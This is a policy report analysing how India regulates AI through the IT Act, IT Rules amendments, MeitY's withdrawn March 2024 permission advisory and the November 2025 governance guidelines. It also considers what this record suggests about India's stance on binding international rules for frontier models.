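# India's domestic AI regulation and what it implies for binding international rules on frontier AI

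## How India regulates AI and what a binding frontier rule is

India has no law specifically for artificial intelligence. The central government has relied on an internet law from 2000, notices on how companies should comply with it, and voluntary guidelines. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and that India should now have a law. Governments and researchers have meanwhile debated international rules for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Hindustan Times reported that Vaishnaw counts India among the world's top three or four AI "ecosystems" and expects it to take part when countries agree on common principles. Can a government's domestic AI rules show whether it would accept binding international rules?

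India's reluctance to burden its own AI industry may not predict its position on binding international rules. It could well object to those too, but a government keeps control of its domestic rules and can usually reverse them faster than it can leave a treaty. India's IT ministry, for example, dropped one demand in March 2024 two weeks after making it. A government can also be strict about one aspect of AI and relaxed about another.

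People within the Indian government disagree about how to regulate AI. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and researchers, and found that this disagreement had led the government to swing between a hands-off approach and direct intervention since 2022. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which issues most national AI policy, favoured a light touch, but one key official who worked on that policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

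### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

The statute at the top of India's AI regulation is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Parliament passed it to give electronic commerce a legal basis, and it has no provision on AI. In the original text, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, keeps online, section 1(2) applies the Act to offences that any person commits outside India, unless the Act provides otherwise.

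Section 87 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 lets the central government make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act" by publishing them in the Official Gazette (Indian Kanoon, *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). It can do this quickly because it doesn't need a new Act of Parliament. The most important set for AI is the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. MeitY amended them on 10 February 2026 to cover AI-generated content, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench (2026). But rules can only carry out the Act, and it is hard to see how the government could base a licensing system for frontier models on a statute about electronic records.

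An advisory, which ranks lower still, is a ministry notice telling companies how to meet duties they already have under existing law. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. MeitY issues them often and on many subjects. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) describes one from December 2026 that called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users concerned. A company that ignores an advisory takes no risk from the advisory itself, but it is still liable if the same conduct breaks the Act or the IT Rules. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* therefore slightly overstates the case when it says platforms could contest advisories, or delay acting on them, without consequence.

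MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), the notice for a draft amendment of March 2026, proposes a new Rule 3(4) that would oblige companies to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines on their duties under the IT Rules. An official later said that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package, as Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported in August. If it does, an advisory will become much more like a rule for the companies covered, because MeitY will be able to create enforceable duties by letter.

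The India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 (the 2025 guidelines) contain principles and recommendations for companies and regulators. *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha 2025) reads them as a plan for industry to regulate itself. The IT Rules also have "Guidelines" in their title, but they are binding because the IT Act attaches legal consequences to guidelines that the government "prescribes" and defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. The 2025 guidelines lack this legal basis, so they are not binding.

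Sector regulators can act without waiting for MeitY. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, supervises banks under its own powers and can set conditions on how they use AI.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

Most of the IT Rules apply to intermediaries, a term Parliament redefined in 2008. Casemine's *Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. The Act lists telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes as examples.

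Section 79 of the IT Act, which UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation* carries in full, gives intermediaries a protection called safe harbour. An intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available if it meets two conditions. First, it must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or play no part in starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. Second, it must observe due diligence, as set out in the IT Rules. It loses the protection if it helped in the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly once it has actual knowledge of it or a government notice.

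Suppose a chatbot defames a doctor in Pune by falsely saying that a court convicted her of fraud. If a patient had posted the same claim on a social network, the law would be fairly clear. The patient wrote it and the network only hosted it, so the network is protected from liability as long as it follows the IT Rules and removes the post when the authorities properly direct it to. Since February 2026 it has had three hours to do so, down from 36, as Sagus Legal's *MeitY Notifies IT (Intermediary Guidelines And Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026) explains.

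The operator's model, rather than an outsider, composed the chatbot's sentence, so it is doubtful that the sentence counts as third-party information. Composing it also looks very much like selecting the information. The operator could still argue that the user began the exchange and was its only recipient. The firm that rents servers to the operator has a much better claim to safe harbour because it only stores and transmits information.

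The government has not settled whether an AI service is an intermediary. It told Parliament in July 2026 that the answer depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The February 2026 provisions on synthetic content do not help the doctor either, because they cover audio and visual material that passes for real. They would apply to a fabricated video of her on trial, but not to a false sentence in plain text.

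A company that loses safe harbour loses a defence rather than paying a fine, and can then be held liable for content under whatever law the content broke. This gives MeitY strong leverage over social networks, which could not survive liability for every post. MeitY has less leverage over a company that only develops models, because a developer that was never an intermediary has no safe harbour to lose.

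### What a rule can target

A rule on AI can apply at four points: when a developer trains a model, when the developer releases it, when someone uses it, and when it produces content.

Training rules govern how a developer builds a model. A government might require developers to give notice before any training run that uses more than a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training compute, or set security standards for the data centre. None of the Indian instruments described above contains such a rule.

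Release rules govern whether and when a developer may offer the finished model to others. The government can require developers to get its permission first, as MeitY did for untested models in its advisory of 1 March 2024 (the March advisory). It can also require pre-release testing. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because the developer publishes their trained parameters for others to run and adapt, and nobody can recall the parameters after that.

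Rules on the use of AI apply to whoever deploys a model. For example, Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* describes the Indian telecom regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October 2026. These would make telecom companies directly accountable for the AI in their networks and services, including AI they buy from vendors, and require them to report serious failures. The regulator could enforce these requirements without knowing how the vendor trained its model.

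Content rules deal with what comes out. The three-hour takedown deadline is one, and so is the duty to label synthetic video.

Microsoft asked for new laws aimed at "highly capable AI foundation models", while Google wanted a proportionate approach focused on use cases, Mohanty and Sahu report. A law like the one Microsoft wanted would probably cover training or release, which Google's approach would leave mostly alone. MeitY later took a position closer to Google's. Its 2025 guidelines govern the applications of AI, not the underlying technology, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Releases Guidelines On AI Governance*.

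India's firmest AI law concerns content, whereas proposals for frontier models tend to concern training and release. This limits what we can infer from India's record about its position on frontier rules. A government could require platforms to delete a fake video within three hours and still refuse to let a foreign inspector examine a training run. It could also leave domestic developers alone while supporting limits on the few companies, mostly abroad, that train the largest models.

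### Binding frontier rules and voluntary commitments

A binding frontier rule is a legal duty concerning frontier models that a treaty or the law of a country other than India imposes on developers or states. A law passed by India's Parliament would not count, however strict, because this report is about rules that India does not control.

Under a treaty, states take on the duty together. For example, they might agree not to allow training runs above a given size without inspection, and each state would then have to enforce this on the developers in its territory. The treaty would bind India only if it consented. India would then normally need a domestic law to bind companies, since a treaty does not usually change Indian law by itself.

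The second form is a foreign law that applies outside its own territory, such as the European Union's AI Act. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It adds duties for the most capable models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An Indian developer that wants European customers has to comply, although India's government had no vote on the text. India has little basis for objecting to extraterritorial laws as such, because section 1(2) of its own IT Act also covers conduct abroad.

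"Acceptance" therefore means different things in the two cases. Accepting a treaty means signing, ratifying and enforcing it. Accepting a foreign law means tolerating it, by letting Indian companies comply, not fighting it in trade talks, and perhaps recognising the results of tests done under it. A government could easily accept one and refuse the other. It might tolerate EU law as a condition of doing business in Europe but reject a treaty with inspectors, or it might prefer a treaty because it would have helped write it.

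Voluntary commitments are promises by companies or governments that no court will enforce. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu contrasted comprehensive legislation in the EU and technology-specific rules in China with the voluntary commitments on which the United States relied. In practice, a rule is binding if breaking it leads to a penalty or exclusion from a market, and voluntary if the only consequence is embarrassment. Because a government gives up so little by making a voluntary promise, India's signature on a declaration is weak evidence that it would sign a treaty with the same words in it. Voluntary texts can become binding, though, as MeitY's advisories would within India under draft Rule 3(4).

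### The 2023 reply and a short chronology

Accounts of India's position usually start with a written answer of 5 April 2023. Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, had asked whether the government would take steps to regulate AI. Vaishnaw replied that the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reports that the answer came a few days after Sridhar Vembu, head of the software company Zoho, had urged the government to regulate AI immediately. Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023) quotes Vaishnaw acknowledging bias, privacy violations, opaque systems and uncertainty over who is responsible for harm. He pointed to official work on best practices as the response.

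Vaishnaw ruled out only a law on the technology's growth, at that time, though people often cite the sentence as a refusal to regulate AI at all. He did not exempt what AI systems produce from existing law, and around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a proposed Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". In a reply that December, MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023), the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar accepted the need for guardrails and named the IT Act and the IT Rules as the framework already protecting users. A year later, another member asked whether a law on the use of AI was coming. In MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), Vaishnaw did not answer yes or no, but cited the IT Rules, the loss of safe harbour for companies that ignore them, and an advisory group working on a framework specific to India.

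The main dates run as follows.

- 5 April 2023: Vaishnaw tells the Lok Sabha that the government is not considering a law on AI's growth.
- 1 March 2024: MeitY issues the March advisory, and on 15 March replaces it with a version that drops the demand for permission.
- 5 November 2025: MeitY releases the 2025 guidelines, which rely on existing law and voluntary measures.
- 10 February 2026: MeitY amends the IT Rules to cover AI-generated content.
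- 8 October 2026: Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, and on 23 October he says the risks call for a law; in early November, Hindustan Times reported, MeitY was still drafting the paper.

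## The March 2024 advisory and its withdrawal

On 1 March 2024, MeitY told companies to get the government's explicit permission before launching AI models that were still under testing, NDTV reported. Two weeks later, it replaced this advisory with a milder one. The episode is relevant to frontier rules because MeitY briefly made the release of a model depend on the government's consent, which it has not done in the IT Rules or the 2025 guidelines.

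### What MeitY asked for on 1 March

MeitY's March advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is a two-page letter to all "intermediaries / platforms". Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group, signed it. He began by complaining that companies were neglecting their due diligence under the IT Rules, then set out what they should do about AI.

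The advisory first required companies to ensure that the AI on their systems did not let users post or share anything listed in Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, including misinformation, impersonation and threats to public order. This mostly restated existing law, but "ensure" set a stricter standard. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) points out that the rule only requires platforms to make reasonable efforts, such as telling users what they may not post. A company could make every reasonable effort and still be unable to ensure that a language model never writes prohibited content.

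The next clause told companies not to permit "any bias or discrimination" on their systems, or any threat to the integrity of elections. Rule 3(1)(b) does not mention bias, and MeitY did not define it, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). No developer could meet a standard of zero bias. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, gave the example of Indian languages with gendered nouns. A model may give a gendered answer where the user expected a neutral one, and a correction that works in English will not work in these languages.

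The clause that caused most of the trouble required companies to get the Government of India's explicit permission before using an "under-testing / unreliable" model or offering it to users on the "Indian Internet". They also had to label the model's output as possibly wrong. Chatterjee did not say which official would give permission, what an application should contain or how long a decision would take. He suggested a "consent popup" to warn users, which was an odd choice because, as JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) noted, such a pop-up exists to obtain consent, and MeitY only wanted companies to inform users.

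Companies also had to explain in their terms of service what would happen to users who dealt in unlawful content, as the IT Rules already required.

A more ambitious clause covered synthetic content. MeitY advised companies to label any text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake if their software "permits or facilitates" its creation, or to embed a permanent, unique identifier in it. The identifier would show that the content came from the company's tools, or reveal the user and the first originator. AZB & Partners noted that the word "facilitates" could cover platforms that only host such material and have no control over how people make it. The firm added that people can easily remove AI watermarks, a weakness the European Commission had already recognised. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and recalled that WhatsApp had technical problems when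 it had to trace the origin of messages.

Chatterjee ended by warning of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law. He asked all intermediaries to comply immediately and to send MeitY an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days. Lexplosion, a compliance firm, took this to mean by 16 March. In *India's IT Ministry Issues 'Advisory' On AI Products* (2024), BTG Advaya doubted that the ministry could manage these reports in a market the size of India's. Cyber cafes are also intermediaries, so on a literal reading every cyber cafe owner in the country had to submit one.

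The clauses differed in force. The ministry told companies they "must" have permission for an unreliable model and "may" use a pop-up, but only "advised" them to add identifiers. The permission requirement had some of the strongest wording, although it had the least support in existing law.

### Deepfakes, Gemini and the election

MeitY presented the March advisory as a continuation of one from December 2023 about deepfakes. The earlier advisory almost certainly dates from 26 December, the date MeitY gave in both the March text and its *Misuse of Advance Technologies* (2024), a reply to the upper house of Parliament on 2 February. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) gives the date as 23 December.

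In that reply Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said the December advisory had told platforms to remind users at every login what content is prohibited, remove misinformation and impersonation (including deepfakes), let victims report violations inside the app, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. He said a platform that neglected these duties would automatically lose its safe harbour. These measures were meant to enforce the existing IT Rules, and none required anyone to get a model approved.

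MeitY said in December that it would watch how platforms complied over the coming weeks and might then amend the rules or the law, Business Standard reported. In January, according to AZB & Partners, it indicated that it might add duties about AI models to Rule 3(1)(b) if the proposed Digital India Act, the planned replacement for the IT Act, took too long. Amending the rule would have given those duties a proper legal form, but MeitY sent a letter instead.

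An answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, about Prime Minister Narendra Modi probably hurried the advisory. Sinha gives the question as "Is Modi a fascist?", while the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, says a journalist asked whether Modi's policies were fascist. Chandrasekhar declared that the answer directly violated the rules for intermediaries and provisions of criminal law. The Press Trust of India reported that MeitY issued the March advisory after this controversy (carried by LatestLY as *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models, calls for labelling content*, 2024).

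The advisory does not mention Google, but the timing, Chandrasekhar's reaction and the clause on bias are fairly convincing evidence linking it to Gemini's answer. The Internet Governance Project compared Gemini with Krutrim, an Indian chatbot whose users had recently found its answers full of errors and fabrications. If the ministry had been worried mainly about unreliability, Krutrim would have been as good a reason to act, yet it attracted far less attention. The subject of Gemini's answer seems to have mattered more than the general error rate of chatbots.

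India was also about to hold a general election. According to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* (2024), the government probably wanted to curb fake news before the vote. Tripathy noted that OpenAI had met Election Commission officials in February to discuss misuse of ChatGPT. The election explains the clause on electoral integrity, and perhaps the haste. It does less to explain the demand for permission, because people can also use a thoroughly tested tool to fake a video of a candidate.

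The ministry's concerns were about speech: deepfakes, a remark about the prime minister, and an election. A frontier AI rule would address what a highly capable model could do if misused or outside its developer's control. The March text does not cover those risks, and it would have allowed the release of a dangerous model without permission if the model's answers were always accurate.

### The legal doubts

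MeitY did not name the provision that allowed it to demand permission, and lawyers who looked for one found little. Tripathy found nothing in the IT Act that would support a licensing system for AI and thought the demand was arguably an overreach. JSA doubted that the ministry's power under the IT Rules to issue guidance to publishers extended to AI governance. The Internet Governance Project noted that the rules do not expressly include AI models among intermediaries or publishers, and thought a court challenge was possible. Sinha counted 17 pending petitions against the validity of the rules themselves.

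Chandrasekhar defended the advisory on the social network X on 4 March. He argued that platforms that released "lab level" AI to the public and caused harm were already liable under criminal law and could lose safe harbour, and that they could protect themselves by asking for permission first. On this account, permission was a kind of government insurance for companies. Sinha asked which law let the government protect a company that had broken the law, and why start-ups should go without the insurance if it was worth having. Chandrasekhar's argument does seem weak, because a judge deciding whether a chatbot had defamed someone would have little reason to care that MeitY had approved the chatbot.

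ThePrint objected more broadly to making rules by advisory, because no regulator, court or parliamentary committee reviews an advisory. The outlet argued that MeitY had done something similar in 2022, when it used an FAQ on reporting data breaches to add duties that the underlying directions did not contain.

The words "under-testing / unreliable" were a separate problem. "Under-testing" could mean that the developer was still testing the model or had not tested it enough, and neither reading gave companies a threshold to work with. India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for AI, as Tripathy pointed out, and even the most widely used tools kept changing and making mistakes. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a site on media and intellectual property law, doubted that any AI platform could guarantee its facts, which would make all of them unreliable. The clause also covered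 "software(s) or algorithm(s)", so, read literally, it required government permission even for a spam filter in its trial phase.

For example, a small company in Bengaluru that had built a Kannada crop-advice chatbot on someone else's model would not have known whether its product was tested, because nobody had said what counted as testing. If it had decided to apply for permission just in case, it would not have known what to put in the application.

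Tripathy compared the advisory with the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers to disclose safety test results to the government but not to apply for a licence. MeitY demanded a licence but did not mention tests, so it would have learned very little about the models it was approving unless officials had later created a testing process.

It was also unclear which companies the advisory covered, because the IT Act and the IT Rules do not define "platform" and it was unsettled whether AI services counted as intermediaries. Tripathy treated ChatGPT as an intermediary, but thought a developer that only supplied its model to other companies might not be one. The advisory would still affect such a developer through its contracts, because customers with their own duties would ask it for warranties, audits and compensation if something went wrong.

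### The backlash and the start-up exemption

The best-known critic was Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, who called the advisory a "bad move by India" on X, according to IPRMENTLAW. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that many other founders said much the same. Sinha quoted start-ups complaining that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approvals. According to the Internet Governance Project, others spoke of a new "license-raj", a reference to the industrial permits that Indian businesses needed for decades before the reforms of 1991. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024), a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, reports that foreign technology firms also took offence.

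The government began to retreat on Monday 4 March, the next working day. Chandrasekhar posted that the advisory was aimed at "significant" platforms and would not apply to start-ups. He blamed the confusion on people who, he said, ought to know better. According to AZB & Partners, Vaishnaw, the senior minister, said the same day that the advisory was not binding and was meant for "significant social media intermediaries".

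The IT Rules define a significant social media intermediary as one that mainly lets users interact with one another and has at least five million registered users in India. Vaishnaw's version was therefore clearer than Chandrasekhar's, but it might well have excluded ChatGPT and Gemini, because chatbots do not put their users in touch with one another. The government had written the rule in response to a chatbot. Neither minister had changed the text, which still addressed all intermediaries and platforms, and IAPP was unsure what legal weight a post on a minister's personal account could have.

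The critics objected to different things. Srinivas and the start-ups disliked having to ask for permission at all. Even a licensing law passed by Parliament with perfect definitions would have taken a small company just as much time and money. Exempting start-ups addressed much of this objection, although the Internet Governance Project thought that size-based rules could hinder competition and would not prevent the harm that AI does.

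The lawyers mostly objected to how MeitY had tried to regulate AI rather than to regulation itself. Khaitan & Co described ensuring the ethical use of AI as "the need of the hour". Tripathy welcomed the end of the permission requirement but explained that MeitY would need parameters, standards and an approval process if it wanted to try again. The start-up exemption did not address the lawyers' objection, because the demand still had no legal basis when it applied only to large companies.

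A binding rule on frontier AI would meet the lawyers' objections more easily than the founders'. If India signed a treaty and Parliament passed a law to implement it, the rule would have a clear legal basis, and companies could tell from a compute threshold whether it covered them. Founders would still dislike licensing, though a rule for the largest models would not apply to most Indian start-ups.

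### What changed on 15 March

MeitY withdrew the March advisory and issued a new one on Friday 15 March, a day before the status reports were due. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* sets out the main differences, as do JSA and AZB & Partners.

| Subject | 1 March text | 15 March text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Not required | Dropped |
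| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Not required | Dropped |
| Label saying that output may be wrong | Required, along with permission | Required | Kept |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested | Suggested, or an equivalent | Kept, slightly looser |
| Bias and electoral integrity | Companies must not permit bias or threats to elections | Same | Kept |
| Terms of service | Must warn users about unlawful content | Same | Kept |
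| Unlawful content | Defined by Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Other laws in force also count | Kept and widened |
| Identifiers on synthetic content | Should help trace the tool, the user or the first originator | Should also help trace whoever alters the content | Kept and widened |
| Models developed from other models | Not mentioned | Need a label if the original model is under-tested or unreliable | Added |

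The last row comes from a clause, quoted by Lokmat Times, that covers "further development on such models". The Bengaluru company would no longer have needed permission for its chatbot, but it would have had to consider the reliability of the underlying model. MeitY also changed "under-testing" to "under-tested" in that clause, which removed one ambiguity but left unclear how much testing was enough.

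Some accounts overstate how much the 15 March text tightened the advisory. The 1 March text already included a threat to prosecute companies and users under the IT Act and other criminal laws, but both JSA and IAPP present this threat as a change made on 15 March. The first text also covered all platforms, although JSA says the revision extended the duties to them from large platforms alone. Only the ministers' later statements had limited the duties to large platforms.

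MeitY never put that limit in writing. AZB & Partners found none of the ministers' clarifications in the revised text and concluded that all intermediaries still had reason to pay attention. The revision dropped the permission requirement for everyone, including start-ups, but start-ups formally had the same labelling and content duties as Google.

It is also debatable how voluntary the new advisory was. IPRMENTLAW reported that MeitY officials called it guidance rather than regulation. Saraf and Partners inferred from its wording and officials' comments that the government expected companies to comply anyway. Tripathy's reading seems the most useful: a company that ignored the advisory might also breach Rule 3 of the IT Rules, which the government could enforce.

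MeitY therefore gave up control over which models companies could release but kept its demands about what those models produced. Its February 2026 amendments made part of those demands binding law.

### Why MeitY reversed itself

Most of the lawyers who commented attributed the reversal to pressure. Saraf and Partners wrote that the backlash forced the government first to exempt start-ups and then to revise the text. AZB & Partners wrote more cautiously that "industry concerns" were presumably the reason. The sequence of events supports this explanation, since founders complained, ministers narrowed the advisory within three days, and MeitY then deleted the most criticised clause. But this is an inference from timing, because none of these firms cites an official who gave that reason. Pressure also does not explain why MeitY widened the clause on identifiers, which Tripathy considered onerous.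 Companies either cared less about that clause or opposed it less successfully.

Bad drafting is another explanation. JSA wrote that MeitY revised the advisory "in light of the ambiguities" in the first version. Sinha, writing on 6 March, before the withdrawal, was reminded of a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015, withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer. The March advisory was badly drafted, because its main terms had no definitions and two ministers described its scope differently on the same day. But if MeitY had only wanted to fix the drafting, it would have defined "platform" and "unreliable" and written in the exemption for start-ups. Instead, it left those gaps and removed the permission requirement. It may have concluded that the requirement needed a new legal power, however it was worded.

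Karthik Nachiappan, a research fellow at ISAS, took a more favourable view, seeing the advisory's issue and withdrawal as evidence of the government's "nimbleness and agility". In his account, the government wants AI's economic benefits but also wants to limit its social and political risks, so it acts when problems arise and adjusts quickly. The revised text put responsibility back on companies but kept the warnings about deepfakes. He also said the confusion had not deterred investors, citing Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian groups Reliance and Tata, although Nvidia had announced those in September 2023, months before the advisory.

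Nachiappan's account fits the speed of the reversal and the survival of the content duties. It explains less well why MeitY changed course, because a government that gives in to lobbying or corrects a blunder can also do so in two weeks. Nachiappan criticised the first text for leaving its targets and consequences unclear, and thought the clarifications had made matters worse. Chandrasekhar defended the advisory, and his posts do not suggest that he regarded it as an experiment.

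Pressure best explains when the government withdrew the advisory and what it chose to drop, and the lack of a legal basis made the permission clause very hard to defend once the pressure came. Nachiappan did not read the withdrawal as a promise never to intervene, and warned that "the hammer will be nearby" if AI applications spread misinformation. His reading has held up fairly well, since the government has gone back to considering vetting models before release.

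## The AI governance guidelines of November 2025

MeitY's 66-page *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) took two committees, a public consultation and about two years to write, whereas the March advisory was a two-page letter. The guidelines deal almost entirely with AI inside India, but a short passage on diplomacy is the closest the government has come to explaining how its domestic approach relates to its foreign policy on AI.

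### From the January draft to the November text

Work on the guidelines began on 9 November 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, according to USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A subcommittee headed by Balaraman Ravindran, who runs the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, wrote a first draft, and MeitY published it on 6 January 2025. The ministry gave the public three weeks to comment, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). It later extended the consultation to 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, and received more than 2,500 submissions.

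In July 2025 MeitY formed an eleven-member committee, again under Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Two other subcommittee members joined him: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. The new members included MeitY officials, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, and Amlan Mohanty, who, with Sahu, had interviewed officials about AI regulation in 2024. Some committee members were building on their own work, since the final text's references include iSPIRT's answers to questions about techno-legal regulation and a paper by Mohanty on making self-regulation work.

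A news report, *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), called the November guidelines a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft. In January the subcommittee wrote that regulation "should aim to minimise the risk of harm", which Storyboard18 put in its headline. In November the committee still wanted to reduce harm, but it shifted the emphasis by presenting innovation and protection as twin goals and adding a principle that favours innovation.

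The subcommittee's list of principles drew on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and included "do no harm", privacy and security. The committee also replaced this list, using seven principles that a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee had written for the financial sector in August 2025. Neither "do no harm" nor privacy is one of the seven. However, the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said at the launch that the guiding principle was "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

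Another change matters more for frontier models: the committee tied voluntary measures to a system's application instead of its capability. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, quotes the subcommittee's earlier proposal that industry make "baseline commitments for high capability/widely deployed systems". These commitments would have been voluntary but would have singled out some systems for their capability. The November guidelines instead suggest basic transparency and a complaints channel for low-risk uses, and possibly more for health or finance. Under this approach, a very capable model would attract extra safeguards only for sensitive uses.

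The subcommittee had also wanted a group to suggest measures for the proposed Digital India Act. But Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that same month that the ministry was in no hurry to pass the law, the Centre for Internet & Society noted. The committee recommended amending the IT Act instead. It kept much of the subcommittee's institutional plan, including a coordinating group across ministries and a database of AI incidents.

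The committee also settled what "techno-legal" meant. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* had found it unclear whether the January draft meant regulating the design of AI systems or only giving regulators better technology. The committee chose the first meaning, in which engineers build legal requirements into the system. Its example was DEPA, an Indian architecture that uses digital consent tokens to control the sharing of personal data. A developer could train a model on that data only as far as people had agreed. The committee admitted that this could reduce performance and would do little to govern the model after training.

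In its response to the consultation, *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the Internet Governance Project asked for more emphasis on innovation and competition. The final text moved in that direction, but it is impossible to tell how much any one of the 2,500 submissions contributed.

### The seven principles and "innovation over restraint"

The committee calls its principles "sutras", after the short rules of classical Indian texts. Trust comes first, as the foundation for the rest. "People First" means that humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible. The other five are innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

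MeitY's committee wrote in its innovation principle that "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Just before this, it said that innovators should aim to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm. The principle applies only when other things are equal, and it favours only responsible innovation. The restraint it ranks lower is "cautionary", which presumably means adopted before anyone has shown harm.

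Suppose an Indian company wants to publish an open-weight model that transcribes medical consultations in a dozen regional languages, which would benefit thousands of clinics. The company's testers report that the model also gives some help to people trying to break into hospital networks, but the testers cannot say how much.

Read strictly, the principle applies only when other things are equal. It does not decide this case, because publishing the model brings both a larger benefit and a larger risk than withholding it. The committee did not explain how to weigh innovation against the separate principle of safety.

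An official could also read it more loosely and treat an unproven risk as no risk, in which case the company should publish. The committee gave this reading some support by asking for a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". That standard suits credit scoring, where lenders have years of records, much better than a rare disaster that has not happened. But the committee also told regulators to give priority to "a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", which would let them act before an attack on a hospital. It advised against mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", without saying who should decide or on what evidence.

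The principle therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay the model, but it doesn't rule out delay. MeitY could bring back something like the permission requirement of March 2024 without contradicting the guidelines if it explained why this was necessary and found a legal basis.

### How the scheme should work

The committee concluded that, given its current assessment of the risks, India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage" because existing laws already covered many of those risks. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person may break both the IT Act and the criminal code. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do may break consumer law.

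Where existing law falls short, the committee preferred targeted amendments. It wanted the government to check whether India's ban on prenatal sex testing, which is meant to prevent sex-selective abortion, covers AI that reads radiology images. It also wanted Parliament to update the IT Act to define the roles of developers, deployers and users. The committee thought safe harbour would not cover many systems that generate or modify content, so it might not protect the operator of the chatbot that defamed a doctor. The committee also suggested considering a copyright exception that would let developers train models on protected works, with safeguards for the owners.

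Sector regulators would enforce most of this and would choose the least burdensome instrument that achieved their aims. Companies would add voluntary codes, technical standards and audits. In return, the government could offer them public certification, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity. The committee expected transparency reports, competitors and parliamentary hearings to put pressure on companies that broke their promises. Regulators might later make some voluntary measures compulsory.

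A national incident database would collect reports from companies, public bodies and individuals. Organisations could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The Centre for Internet & Society objected to the January version of this proposal because a database records harm after it happens, whereas a risk assessment is done before deployment. The objection still applies, although the committee separately recommended a risk classification framework.

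Liability would be "graded", meaning that each company's responsibility would depend on what it did, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took.

MeitY's committee gave central roles to three bodies. It proposed a new AI Governance Group to set policy across ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise that group. It wanted the existing AI Safety Institute to test systems, do research and draft standards. It gave none of them the power to fine a company or block a model. The January subcommittee had advised against giving the coordinating group or its secretariat a basis in statute at that stage.

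### A refused loan

Suppose a woman who runs a tailoring shop in Nagpur applies for a loan through her bank's app. The bank bought its credit model from a vendor that trained it mostly on salaried borrowers. The model rates her as likely to default because her income is irregular, and the bank refuses the loan.

She could first complain to the bank. The committee wanted every organisation that deploys AI to offer a complaints channel in several languages and respond within a reasonable time. But she might not know that a model was involved. The RBI's digital lending guidelines of 2022 already require transparency and accountability in automated decisions. MeitY's committee said those guidelines were "now expected" to include fairness audits and disclosure of AI credit scoring, so she could not yet count on either.

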